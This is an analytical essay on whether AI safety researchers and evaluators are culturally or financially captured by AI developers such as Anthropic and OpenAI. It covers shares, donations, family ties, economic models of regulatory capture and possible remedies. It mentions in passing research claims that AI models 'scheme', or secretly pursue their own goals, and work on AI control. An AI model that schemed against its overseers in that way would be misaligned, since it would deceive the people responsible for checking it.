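Developers have the most capable models, and outsiders usually can't see inside them. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they must work in industry to study such models, and that work done without access can feel less relevant. But some employees say they have little more access than academics do. If they are right, at least some people who move to a developer gain more prestige than scientific advantage.

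Prestige may also affect what outsiders choose to study. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal parts, became very popular among young safety researchers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called this interest "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers associated with them. The computer scientists Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked that the subject offered students, funding and free pizza. But Anthropic's early work was interesting enough to attract people on its merits. *What just happened?*, which is otherwise very critical of the company, praises that work. Google DeepMind has also cut back some of its work on the subject, so the leading developers don't all have the same research priorities.

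Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, looked for Kwak's mechanisms in American AI policy. They conducted 17 interviews with experts from government, universities and civil society, none of whom worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The experts named status as a channel of industry influence in seven interviews, compared with 15 for agenda-setting and 13 for ordinary advocacy. Most did not think industry had already captured American policy. The study was about influence on officials, so it gives only indirect support to a claim about safety researchers.

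### Families, friends and offices

Anthropic has the clearest example of a family tie. Mathews and Goldman (2025) report in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* that Holden Karnofsky joined the company in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules on which safeguards its models need as they grow more capable. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and used to be a housemate of her brother Dario, the chief executive. He sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 and co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving. Joe Carlsmith, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, has since moved to Anthropic too.

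Karnofsky is an employee, not an outside overseer, and he reports to the chief science officer rather than to his wife. But the policy he works on is supposed to restrain Anthropic, so if he wanted stricter rules, he would have to ask for limits on a company run by his wife and brother-in-law. Mathews and Goldman do not report that he has favoured the company. The family tie is a reason for outsiders to check the policy themselves, but it is not evidence that the policy's contents are wrong.

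Other ties connect developers with evaluators, funders and government. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit where the evaluator METR began as a project. When Transformer described these links, he was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and his wife was a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving, one of the field's main funders.

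A journalist at Transformer thinks it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without several close friends, colleagues or partners in the same office or at a leading developer, though this is an impression rather than a count. Funders and researchers there often live and work in the same few buildings. Newcomers can enter the network through training programmes such as MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors and depends on donors close to effective altruism. Applications have risen about twentyfold in three years.

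Much of this has ordinary explanations. The field was tiny for years, and academics often marry one another too. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, said he found it much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. People who spoke to Transformer said that researchers generally handle conflicts of interest in good faith. Transformer also published a critical article about Coefficient Giving's circle, even though Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

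### Questions that are hard to check

Kwak's condition about technical complexity matters because people who can't check an argument tend to rely on whoever is making it. One example in AI is the argument about "compute overhang". If the world keeps making more chips while the methods for training AI lag behind, developers could run a much better method on all those chips as soon as someone found it, and AI might become far more capable with little warning. On this view, a developer that improves its methods early, as it already wants to do, makes the world safer by spreading the progress out.

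*What just happened?* recalls Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, making this argument in person in 2022 or 2023. The writer, who worked at OpenAI, accepted it. Later the writer heard that Altman wanted to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would work against the plan he had defended by increasing the supply of chips. The writer concluded that Altman had not been honest about his motives, and now thinks they had avoided considering whether to stop trusting him.

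Altman may instead have changed his mind, or thought that other benefits of the factories outweighed the danger. The argument also had serious defenders, including Christiano, who wrote that early investment in language models would slow later progress by using up the easy improvements. A researcher could have accepted the argument on its merits, and *What just happened?* concedes that it is hard to know why any particular person did. But the writer makes a narrower claim, that they personally avoided thinking about a doubt that could have been raised at the time.

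AI safety in the Bay Area fits all five conditions quite well, which makes it reasonable to suspect cultural capture. The fit doesn't justify much more than suspicion, because Kwak offers the conditions as a judgement and doesn't test whether they predict which overseers make mistakes. Vaccine researchers who work in a small field and have old friends at drug companies would probably fit the conditions too, but they might still be right about the vaccines.

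The conditions also don't show which way the researchers' judgement would lean. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who examined claims that AI models "scheme", or secretly pursue goals of their own. They warned that many of these claims came from a small, tight-knit set of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon and might therefore see danger in ambiguous behaviour. They compared this with the mistakes of scientists who tried to teach language to apes 50 years ago. If they are right, the community's shared outlook sometimes leads it to overestimate the danger of developers' models. That isn't always bad for the developers, since some cite the danger to argue that they should be the ones to build AI.

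### Testimony from former insiders

Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, replied to Elmore four days after her post. He agreed with the gist of it and said that he had struggled with courage, especially while at the company. He wrote that AI companies had made it "cool to race forward" and uncool to say that doing so might well kill everyone. He added that peer pressure, money and status had strong effects, "including on people who think they are unaffected".

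Esben Kran, a technical researcher who works with developers when he thinks it improves safety, also agreed with much of Elmore's complaint. He wrote that the policy professionals he met were terrified of mentioning extinction or a pause, and he invited insiders to correct him.

Much of this testimony is about people staying silent, but Kwak's theory is about what overseers believe. Someone who privately thinks a developer is reckless but says nothing has kept her own judgement, so she doesn't fit the theory. The public may be no better off than if her beliefs had changed, but the remedy would be different. She might need only an anonymous survey or a secure job to speak up, whereas someone whose beliefs had changed would give the same answer in private. Silence can also change beliefs, because people who keep quiet for long enough may come to believe that there was nothing to say. Kokotajlo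 lists financial incentives alongside peer pressure and status, so his reply also supports the material explanation.

*What just happened?* comes closer to describing a change in belief. Its writer reread an old forum post that questioned the community's attitude to AI companies, found their own strong downvote on it, and attributes that vote to fear that the community would alienate OpenAI. The writer also says that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of the reason for joining the company, and that the social life there later distorted people's reasoning further.

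Admissions like these deserve more weight than accusations against other people, because they are embarrassing to make and come from people who saw the pressure at first hand. But both writers are looking back after becoming critics of the companies, and people who have changed sides often explain their old views as a lack of courage. If Kwak is right that people can't easily tell where such beliefs came from, these writers may also be wrong about the causes of their own. Someone who worked at OpenAI and felt no pressure would also have had little reason to write about it.

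This testimony is good evidence that the pressure exists and that some thoughtful people have given in to it, but it doesn't show how common that is. The forum's votes are slight evidence that it isn't common, since Elmore's post scored 39 and Kokotajlo's reply scored 42. A community too frightened to criticise AI companies would presumably have been less friendly to both, although people risk nothing by upvoting.

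### The critics' own loyalties

A commenter who posts as Denkenberger asked Elmore whether she had seen any polls. Denkenberger guessed that most effective altruists and rationalists would oppose a pause because they thought it would increase the overall risk, but would also dislike developers' racing and resistance to regulation. Elmore answered that she was talking about the influential people in the Bay Area and Washington, not the movement's members in other countries. The distinction is fair, but it means a survey of the whole movement couldn't prove her wrong.

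The two then argued about Carl Shulman, a researcher whose doubts about a pause many members respect. Elmore said that Shulman opposed only a pause by one party alone, and that people's eagerness to read him otherwise was "telling". Denkenberger replied with a quotation in which Shulman says that a pause would do more good later, when the danger is greater, and that other measures are a better use of political influence now. Shulman may be mistaken, but someone with no friends at any developer could hold the same view for the same reasons. If a critic treats every argument against a pause as evidence of capture, no argument can count against the claim that researchers are captured.

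Advocates of a pause also belong to groups and have audiences to please. Elmore leads an organisation that mainly campaigns for a pause, and she says funders have rejected her grant applications because they don't like protests. In Shapira's *Holly Elmore exposes AI doom enablers*, her host introduced himself as a supporter and member of PauseAI US. Alfour raises money for ControlAI and complains that donors keep asking him why they shouldn't fund something less awkward. A speaker can gain status among people who prize courage by being harsher about the companies than the evidence supports, just as a reviewer can gain it elsewhere by seeming level-headed.

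Members of such groups can still disagree with their leaders in public. After Elmore led a protest at OpenAI in February 2024, Mikhail Samin, one of the protesters, publicly argued that the protest's message had misled people about the company's work with the Pentagon. Elmore acknowledged that her press release had confused OpenAI's charter with its usage policy, said she had corrected the mistake when she found it, and rejected the broader accusation.

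Alfour offers a test that depends less on anyone's motives. Policy experts had told ControlAI that politicians wouldn't listen to talk of extinction. In a little over a year, it briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 of them backed its campaign. A critic who replied to Alfour counted only about 35 of the House of Commons' 650 members among the 112. He looked up five of them and found just one who had spoken publicly about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The lawmakers' support suggests that the experts were too pessimistic about what politicians would listen to, but we can't tell from it whether they gave that advice to protect their friends or because they had honestly misjudged Parliament.

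As with the bank regulators, friendships help whichever side the overseers know better. In the Bay Area, safety researchers are likely to know the developers better than they know the protesters.

### Remedies, and the value of contact

Kwak expects cultural capture to be harder to prevent than bribery, because no rule can stop an official from wanting to get along with people she sees regularly. He suggests several ways to limit it, most of which could be adapted to AI safety.

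One remedy is to recruit overseers from a wider range of backgrounds. An evaluator could hire career inspectors of aircraft or chemical plants who have no ties to the LessWrong community. They would need time to learn about the models, and strangers take longer to vet, as Altair found. But they might notice things that the community has stopped questioning. Mainstream language researchers complain, for example, that newcomers to interpretability keep reinventing existing methods.

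Another option is to appoint an independent devil's advocate within the organisation. Kwak cites an experiment on legal disputes in which researchers made each side list the weaknesses in its own case. This removed each side's bias towards its own position and made it easier for them to settle. A team reviewing a developer's risk report could give one member the job of arguing that the model is more dangerous than the report claims. Disagreeing would then be part of her job, and she would lose fewer friends over it. But her colleagues might take her objections less seriously for the same reason, so the team should have to answer them in writing.

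Kwak also considers giving outside groups a formal role. In "tripartism", a nongovernmental organisation gets full access to the regulatory process and the right to act itself against companies that break the rules. Several organisations compete for this position, which makes it harder for the industry to win over whichever one holds it. Wei and colleagues likewise recommend more access for civil society, along with independent funding and more technical expertise in government. In AI, an organisation with the right skills may well have the same friends and donors as the existing evaluators. PauseAI US would bring a different outlook but start from the position that development should stop.

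Outside review has a similar difficulty. Kwak likes the idea of a general government office checking a specialist agency's work because the office's staff would have different loyalties and friends. METR is formally independent of Anthropic, but many of its staff come from the same community, so its reviews protect less against cultural capture than against a company marking its own work. Academic reviewers would be more distant, though they can also be captured, and journals and conferences are slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, pointed out that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time at the pace of AI development.

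The most drastic remedy is to avoid developers altogether. Elmore thinks it should hurt to work with AI companies, and that people should look for excuses not to, even when they have an important reason. Kwak, by contrast, sees cultural capture as a by-product of contact that regulators need. Close relationships that bias regulators can also help them share information and cooperate. He cites work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty suggesting that how much an agency can learn from a firm may depend on how similar their preferences are. A company has less reason to be open with someone it expects to use everything against it.

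METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports relied on internal drafts and answers that the company had no legal duty to provide. Anthropic would probably have been slower to share them with an organisation that wanted to shut its research down. An evaluator could try to address this by having staff who know the developer well gather the facts and people without ties to it interpret them. The second group would be harder to flatter but would still depend on their better-connected colleagues to recognise which facts were worth asking for.

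## The view that money and careers explain the ties

A safety researcher may go easy on a developer because she owns its shares, hopes for a job there or needs its permission to study its models. On the more traditional view of capture, such interests explain most of what Kwak attributes to identity, status and relationships. Talk of a shared mission is then mostly a euphemism for a shared interest in the company's success. This view is also easier to investigate, because shares and grants can be counted and admiration can't.

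### Laffont and Tirole's model

In Stigler's theory, politicians sell an industry the power of the state. An overseer can also sell her silence, and *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) models that trade. In the model, an agency inspects a monopoly firm, and Congress decides how much to pay the firm. Congress lacks the time and expertise to inspect the firm itself, so it relies on the agency's reports.

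1. The firm knows whether its costs are low or high, but Congress doesn't. A low-cost firm can therefore pretend to have high costs and keep the difference as extra profit.
2. The agency investigates. Sometimes it finds proof of the firm's true costs and sometimes it finds nothing. It can't forge proof, but it can hide what it found and say that the search failed.
3. If the agency hands over proof that costs are low, Congress pays less and the extra profit disappears. The firm would give up anything short of that profit to keep the agency quiet.
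4. Favours lose value on the way. A bribe may lead to prosecution, and an official would rather have cash than a dinner that cost the same. Giving the agency something it values at $1 therefore costs the firm more than $1.
5. Congress can reward the agency by paying it more for proof than for an empty report.

The agency will report what it found if

(1 + λ)(s₁ − s₀) ≥ Φ

Here Φ is the firm's extra profit, s₁ is the agency's income if it hands over proof, and s₀ is its income if it reports nothing. λ is the additional cost to the firm of delivering each dollar's worth of favours. The left side is what the firm would have to spend to make up for the agency's lost reward. If that is less than Φ, the firm can afford to buy the agency's silence and both gain.

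Suppose, with invented numbers, that the truth would cost the firm $12 million and that each $1 of value to the agency costs the firm $1.50. The most it can offer is then worth $8 million to the agency. If Congress pays only $5 million extra for proof, the agency will hide it. Congress could prevent this in several ways:

| Case | Firm's stake | Cost of $1 of favours | Most the firm can offer | Reward for reporting | Result |
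|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $12m | $1.50 | $8m | $5m | Conceals |
| Larger reward | $12m | $1.50 | $8m | $9m | Reports |
| Stricter bribery laws | $12m | $3.00 | $4m | $5m | Reports |
| Smaller stake | $6m | $1.50 | $4m | $5m | Reports |

An agency on a flat salary is in the weakest position, because it earns nothing extra for reporting and almost any offer will tempt it. Real officials also have consciences. *Corporations and Regulators* (2013), which uses a simpler model of the same bargain, treats integrity as an additional loss that the regulator suffers if she colludes. If she has enough integrity, the firm would have to pay her more than it stands to gain.

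In Laffont and Tirole's model, Congress does best to prevent bribery altogether, partly by letting the firm keep less of what it saves by cutting costs. This reduces the firm's stake, but the firm also makes less effort to cut costs, and prices can rise. The public therefore pays for the precautions even though nobody takes a bribe. The absence of scandals in an industry is thus poor evidence that the temptation is small.

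### An evaluator that depends on access

Suppose an external evaluator finds signs that a new model is more dangerous than its developer claims. Outsiders can't run the same tests, so they rely on the evaluator much as Congress relies on the agency. A delayed release would cost the developer $50 million. The developer offers the evaluator no money, but the evaluator needs early access to the next model, and that access is worth $4 million to its research.

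Access is a much more efficient favour than a bribe because the developer already has the model. Access worth $4 million to the evaluator might cost the developer only $100,000 in staff time. This would make λ negative in the inequality, whereas Laffont and Tirole assume it is positive. The evaluator also has no equivalent of the Congress in their model, which rewards the agency for reporting bad news. Only its reputation, the goodwill of donors who value candour, and its staff's consciences weigh against the $4 million.

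An evaluator that expects to lose access over a harsh report can soften it without any offer from the developer. But the developer may not be willing to cut off access, because the evaluator could say so publicly, and the developer would lose much of the credibility it wanted from an outside review. An evaluator that works with several developers can also more easily risk offending one of them. In the model, the prospect of losing access can keep an evaluator quiet, but we would need to know how strong these other pressures are to say whether it does.

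The comparison is weakest where the evidence is vague. The agency in Laffont and Tirole's model either shows its proof or hides it, but an evaluator also has to decide whether to call a risk "low" or "very low". An evaluator can publish every test result and still favour the developer in its choice of words.

### Shares, salaries and later jobs

Safety staff who own shares in their employer have the most obvious financial interest. In May 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20 per cent of the shares of staff who had been there for at least two years, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The offer, capped at $2 million a person, valued the company at $61.5 billion. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its market value was $1.5 trillion. An employee who had kept $1 million of shares since the buyback would have had about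 $24 million, less any dilution from new shares. OpenAI's employees have also been able to sell shares, and raised $6.6 billion in one sale.

Anthropic's managers seem to take the problem seriously. Fortune (2026) relays a report that interviewers ask job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. One candidate admitted to being unhappy at the prospect. Dario Amodei has reportedly worried about whether the company can retain people who are committed to its mission when the rewards are so large. Interviewers can reject candidates who give the wrong answer, but they can't reliably predict how the people they hire will act once their shares are worth millions.

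Shares also account for much of the pay gap between developers and nonprofits, since a nonprofit has none to offer. The shares that Anthropic's employees have promised to charity are worth about $23 billion by one estimate. That averages more than $4 million for each of its 5,300 staff, although early employees presumably account for most of it. METR has to compete with such offers when it recruits. But researchers who stay at a nonprofit despite the gap have shown that money isn't their only concern, so the gap is better evidence of pressure on a developer's staff than on its outside reviewers.

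Outside reviewers may still want to join a developer later. Laffont and Tirole quote a former US assistant secretary of defense who said that officers could hurt their chances of a second career by being too tough on contractors. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (DeChiara and Schwarz, 2023) explains why a job can work better than a bribe. Bribes have to be secret, but hiring is public, so a firm that hires lenient regulators shows the next ones that leniency is rewarded. The firm can also always say that it hired them for their skills.

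AI developers could often say truthfully that they hire evaluators for their expertise. Someone who has spent two years looking for faults in models is a good hire for a safety team, and a developer that hired its harshest reviewers would encourage other reviewers to be harsh. A list of people who moved from evaluators to developers therefore proves little without a record of how critical they were beforehand and a comparison with colleagues who got no offer.

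Computing credits are a smaller source of influence, at least on known figures. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised at least 400 nonprofits a $10,000 grant each and free use of Claude. The programme is for nonprofits in general, not safety evaluators, and $10,000 is unlikely to change anyone's opinion. Credits could matter much more to an independent researcher whose experiments run a model millions of times.

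### Donations from employees' shares

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the pledge at $37.8 billion in March 2026. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) put it at nearly $80 billion by late October, and the flotation raised it to $112 billion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) points out that, according to the company's filing, the founders can withdraw the pledge.

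Other employees can also donate shares, and the company matches their gifts. It gives three shares for each one an early employee donates, on up to half of their holdings, and one for each a later employee donates, on up to a quarter. When an early employee donates $1 million of matched shares, charities therefore receive $4 million. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that the match could add $53 billion to the $23 billion employees have promised. The other $80 billion in the headline is a 5 per cent stake in the company held by its new Public Benefit Fund. The fund's first announced commitment is $200 million to study how AI affects workers.

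Little of this money can have reached safety organisations yet. Employees were able to sell up to $6 billion of shares in early 2026, but many spent the proceeds of earlier sales on exercising their options, according to one employee. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that many staff can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Nobody knows how they will divide their gifts between AI safety, malaria nets and animal welfare, though TechCrunch's interviews suggest that groups linked to effective altruism and AI safety will do well.

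If a twentieth of the employees' pledges and the company's match went to AI safety, the field would receive $3.8 billion, enough to transform it. By comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion to all its causes since 2014. Other companies may add to the total. The Next Web's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* predicts that a listing by OpenAI would release money for similar causes.

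Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, has written that employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company. The policy requires reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. A nonprofit that depends on gifts of Anthropic shares might technically comply with that rule, but its income would still rise and fall with the share price.

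The likely recipients have different rules on money from AI developers and their staff. METR refuses gifts from the leading developers' staff and told Transformer that it has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, accepts money from large developers. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from developers' employees when Transformer asked.

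### The argument about donor-funded oversight

The spring 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum that applied the idea of capture to grantmakers also argued that such gifts can weaken oversight even if no donor interferes. Its author compares a safety nonprofit to a research institute that tests a drug company's products with the company's money. The drugs may be good and the researchers honest, but the institute will find it harder to say a drug doesn't work. The author thinks the important question is whether the institute could afford to reach that conclusion, even if it never has to.

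Donors wouldn't need to coordinate, because colleagues with so much in common might often find the same work sensible. Evaluations that fit into Anthropic's existing policy would attract money more easily than a campaign to stop the company from training new models.

Suppose two evaluators each start with a budget of $2 million, and one tends to reassure developers while the other tends to alarm them. If donors increase the first budget by 30 per cent a year and the second by 5 per cent, after five years the reassuring evaluator will have about $7.4 million and the other about $2.6 million. The public will then get nearly three-quarters of its evaluation, measured by spending, from the reassuring one. An investigation of individual researchers would find nothing wrong, because neither evaluator has changed its views or hidden a result.

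This is a serious argument about risk, but it stretches the word "capture" to include dependence, which is only a reason to expect capture. On the author's account, a nonprofit too financially dependent to criticise Anthropic would count as captured even if it never had reason to criticise the company and the public had lost nothing.

The author also names developments that might prevent the problem. Governments are spending more on AI safety, including in Britain and the European Union. Foundations outside effective altruism, such as Hewlett, MacArthur and Sloan, have begun to fund the field. If their money grows as quickly as Anthropic's, the worst version of the problem may never occur. The author offers some numerical predictions that others can check. Government funders would have interests too, since a government that wants its country to lead in AI may also prefer reassuring results.

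#### An employee's reply

In an online discussion, someone asked a new Anthropic employee why he felt comfortable taking equity in a company whose model he would be evaluating. A colleague who owns shares replied that they had almost no effect on his or her own decisions. The colleague could hardly remember thinking about them when arguing inside the company for something that would cost it money, and had made a binding pledge to give half of them away.

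Another participant objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee agreed that outsiders had no reason to take the claim on trust, and said that other pressures were much stronger, including colleagues, a secure and prestigious job, and the wish not to hurt people's feelings. The employee thought that choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco probably affected a person's views at least ten times as much as owning shares did. The employee was therefore disputing material capture but largely conceding cultural capture. This is one person's guess about his or her own mind, but it is somewhat more credible because people don't usually admit to one bias in order to deny another.

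The employee also gave a reason to doubt that pledges will solve the problem. Many colleagues plan to give to the same causes, so someone who cares about those causes wants Anthropic to make money, whoever owns the shares. Giving away her own shares would barely change that. An outside evaluator who never owned any would also want Anthropic to make money if she thinks that donations from its staff will save many lives.

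The new colleague was more worried about the shares. He accepted that they could bias his judgement or give him a reason to want something other than what was best for the world. He still planned to take them, partly to donate and partly for his own freedom and a possible family, and to reconsider later.

### Evidence from medicine

Nobody has measured how much funding changes the findings of AI evaluators, but researchers have studied the same question in medicine for decades. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies with other funders. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 studies with other funders found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored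 ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

Poor methods didn't explain the gap. The sponsored studies were about as sound as the others on most standard measures, and they more often had good blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who got which treatment. The reviewers conclude that sponsorship causes a bias that the usual checks miss. A company might, for example, test its drug against a weak competitor. It might also pay mainly for trials of drugs it already expects to work, which would produce part of the gap without any bias in the research.

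A smaller finding of the review was that conclusions were less likely to agree with the results in sponsored studies than in unsponsored ones (a risk ratio of 0.83, from six papers). This is a reason for readers of a safety evaluation to give more weight to the test results than to how the summary describes them.

The closest AI equivalent to industry-funded medical research is a developer's own risk report, since the developer both funds and writes it. A review by METR is much less similar, and a nonprofit that receives donations from some of a developer's employees falls somewhere in between. The medical figures make it likely that money will have some effect on AI research, but they don't justify applying the 1.27 figure to METR.

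### What would happen without the money

If money explains the leniency, an employee who sold all her shares and had no wish to stay in the industry should start to judge her old employer as strictly as a stranger would. If Kwak is right, her judgement would change little while she kept the same friends and still admired the same people. She might become stricter if she moved to another city and lost touch with them, even if she kept all her shares.

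The size of the financial interest should matter too. Anthropic's valuation rose about 24-fold between the May 2025 buyback and the flotation, and its employees' friendships can't have grown nearly as fast. If shares were the main cause, safety staff there should have become noticeably more lenient over those 18 months. They should also have changed more than staff at Google DeepMind, whose parent company's share price depends heavily on search and advertising.

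Such comparisons can't easily separate the effect of money from other influences. People who give up their shares are probably less interested in money to begin with, and someone who leaves a developer usually loses her salary and her daily contact with colleagues at the same time. If cognitive dissonance has already changed a researcher's beliefs about her employer, she may keep those beliefs after she gives up her shares.

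Laffont and Tirole list personal relationships among the ways an industry can reward officials, along with bribes and later jobs. On that approach, a friend's approval is another reward. But a theory that counts everything people value as a reward can explain any behaviour, and it would no longer be an alternative to Kwak's. The two accounts still differ on what the overseer knows. Laffont and Tirole's agency has the proof and chooses to hide it, whereas Kwak's regulator sincerely believes there is nothing to report. Private notes harsher than the published report would be evidence of a bargain like the one Laffont and Tirole describe, although fear of upsetting friends could also explain the difference.

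### Divestment, disclosure and mixed funding

The most direct remedy is to remove reviewers' financial stake in the developer. A developer could pay safety staff in cash instead of shares, keeping their total pay the same. Paying them less would give people who care about both safety and money more reason to work on making models more capable instead. Cash wouldn't remove the stake entirely, because an employee could still fear losing her salary.

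Funders can also give up their personal financial interest in AI developers. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the couple who fund Coefficient Giving, were early investors in Anthropic. In 2025 they moved their stake to a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally, but the nonprofit will still have more to give away if Anthropic prospers.

Disclosure is an easier remedy. An evaluator could publish how much of its budget comes from people with shares in each developer, and researchers could list their own holdings and job offers. Readers could then decide how far to discount the findings, and investigators could make the kind of comparison Cochrane made, which requires knowing who paid for each study. Anthropic's employees can make this harder if they give through donor-advised funds, which pass money on at the donor's suggestion and can keep the donor's name private. Anthropic also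 has more to disclose about the Public Benefit Fund. Dagens PS's *Anthropic ger bort fem procent*, a Swedish report from before the flotation, noted that the company had ruled out using the fund for political donations or lobbying but had not yet explained how it would govern the fund.

Having several funders limits how much money any one of them can threaten to withdraw. An evaluator that gets $6 million of a $10 million budget from Anthropic's employees can't easily risk offending them. If no group gave more than $1 million, a modest reputation for honesty might be worth more to the evaluator than any single donor's goodwill. Coefficient Giving has asked for more funders to join the field, partly to correct its own blind spots.

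However, opposing donors won't necessarily cancel each other out. In an extension of their model, Laffont and Tirole add environmentalists who want the firm to produce less. The firm wants the agency to hide proof that the firm's costs are low, and the environmentalists want it to hide proof that those costs are high, so Congress has to contend with pressure on the agency to stay silent in both cases. An AI evaluator funded by both developers' staff and campaigners for a pause could similarly become reluctant to publish clear evidence of either danger or safety. To avoid this, its funders would need to promise several years of funding in advance, whatever it found.

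## The view that researchers and developers agree for good reasons

Defenders of safety researchers think that much of the researchers' agreement with AI developers comes from evidence that would lead anyone to the same conclusions. Structural engineers who check one another's bridges often went to the same universities and have worked for the same firms, but they agree about how much weight a steel beam can bear because anyone who loads a beam until it bends will get the same answer.

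The strongest version of this view is that the critics are right about the marriages, shared houses and shareholdings, but that these ties don't explain what researchers believe. People who work closely with developers know more about the models than almost anyone else outside the companies, so if they worry less about a particular model than a campaigner does, it may be because they have seen more of the evidence. If a developer's staff share the researchers' worries about future models, the researchers may have persuaded them. Kwak concedes that his case against the bank regulators is weaker if the argument for free markets had genuinely convinced them.

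Carpenter and Moss compare the usual evidence for capture to a bitter argument that neighbours saw between a father and son days before the father was murdered. Detectives might reasonably investigate the son, but a court couldn't convict him on the argument alone. Defenders would likewise say that a researcher's friendships at Anthropic or Google DeepMind may justify scrutiny but don't prove capture.

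### Three routes to agreement

Researchers and developers could agree without cultural capture. They may have seen the same evidence, people may have taken jobs where the views they already held were common, or researchers may have persuaded developers.

The simplest explanation for the agreement is that both sides have seen the same evidence. METR, for example, accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 partly because of its own tests. But a company can influence which evidence both sides see. Kwak cites the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's work on "information capture". American agencies have to consider every submission, so an industry can swamp officials with complex material that they can't check properly. An AI evaluator is more likely to get too little information, since the developer decides what to hand over. The two sides might then agree about the evidence they have seen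 and both be wrong about the model.

Selection can produce agreement even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that 30 of 100 safety researchers think the world is safer if careful people build powerful AI first, and that a developer hires 20 of those 30 as its whole safety team. Everyone on the team will support the developer's strategy, and will have held that view before being hired, much as Anthropic's founders worried about safety before they had a company. But an outsider who asks only those 20 will hear unanimous support for a strategy that most of the field doesn't support. A company that chose its outside reviewers this way could get the verdict it wanted even if every reviewer was sincere.

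Persuasion is harder for critics to explain, because the influence runs from the overseer to the company.

### How capability thresholds reached Anthropic's policy

A capability threshold is the point at which a model can do something dangerous enough to require stronger safeguards. If tests showed, for example, that a model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon, the developer would have to protect it better against theft and misuse before going further. Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, the nonprofit project that became METR, were building a framework around this idea before Anthropic adopted it.

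ARC Evals' *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes the aim of these policies as keeping protective measures ahead of AI systems' dangerous capabilities. A developer would say which capabilities it could handle safely with its current safeguards, and when it would have to stop deploying its models or making them more capable until the safeguards improved. A copy of the text on the Effective Altruism Forum, *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices*, mentions that ARC Evals had been consulting several parties about such policies.

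People who disagreed about the danger could still accept the idea. *ARC Evals responsible scaling policies*, a forum post in favour of it, points out that even those who think the risk is very small should be able to agree on warning signs. People who expect the signs to appear want a promise to act on them, and those who don't can make that promise while giving up little.

When Anthropic announced its policy, it credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the broader framework, although Anthropic published the policy on 19 September 2023, a week before the date on ARC Evals' own account. Anthropic also said that ARC Evals' expertise had been instrumental in designing the company's evaluation procedures. The original version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes its commitments as "in the spirit of" the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing and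 of emerging government proposals.

The British government also came to advocate such policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* welcomed this and said the company would like every leading developer to adopt one. It said that perhaps the most notable part of Anthropic's own policy was the commitment to pause scaling or delay new models whenever their capabilities outpaced the company's safety procedures.

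External evaluation has also become more formal since METR's early work with OpenAI and Anthropic. By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had sections on how to select external reviewers, when they get access and what their reviews contain. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in METR's pilot that year.

Anthropic took an important idea from outsiders, but that doesn't prove the outsiders were free of capture. ARC Evals wanted policies that "aren't unduly burdensome" and don't prevent development when it is safe, so it was proposing something developers could accept. A researcher might propose a mild rule because she knows a stricter one would fail, or because she would hate to ask her friends to stop. The company would be equally happy to adopt the rule in either case.

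A proposal that could hurt a developer's business is therefore a better test of researchers' persuasion than one that carries little risk. Anthropic promised to pause even though the promise could have lost it its place among the leading developers. But Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that, under a rewritten policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The researchers had real influence, but competition seems to have shortened it on the issue that mattered most to the company's business.

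### Shlegeris's case for working with the companies

Buck Shlegeris's *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* (2025) argues that contact with developers, which critics usually treat as a danger to a researcher's judgement, can also improve it. Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control, which means preventing a model from doing serious harm even if it is trying to. He contrasts "radicals", such as PauseAI, who want burdensome restrictions on AI development, with "moderates" like himself, who look for fairly undemanding safety measures that companies might adopt and try to get them to do a little more.

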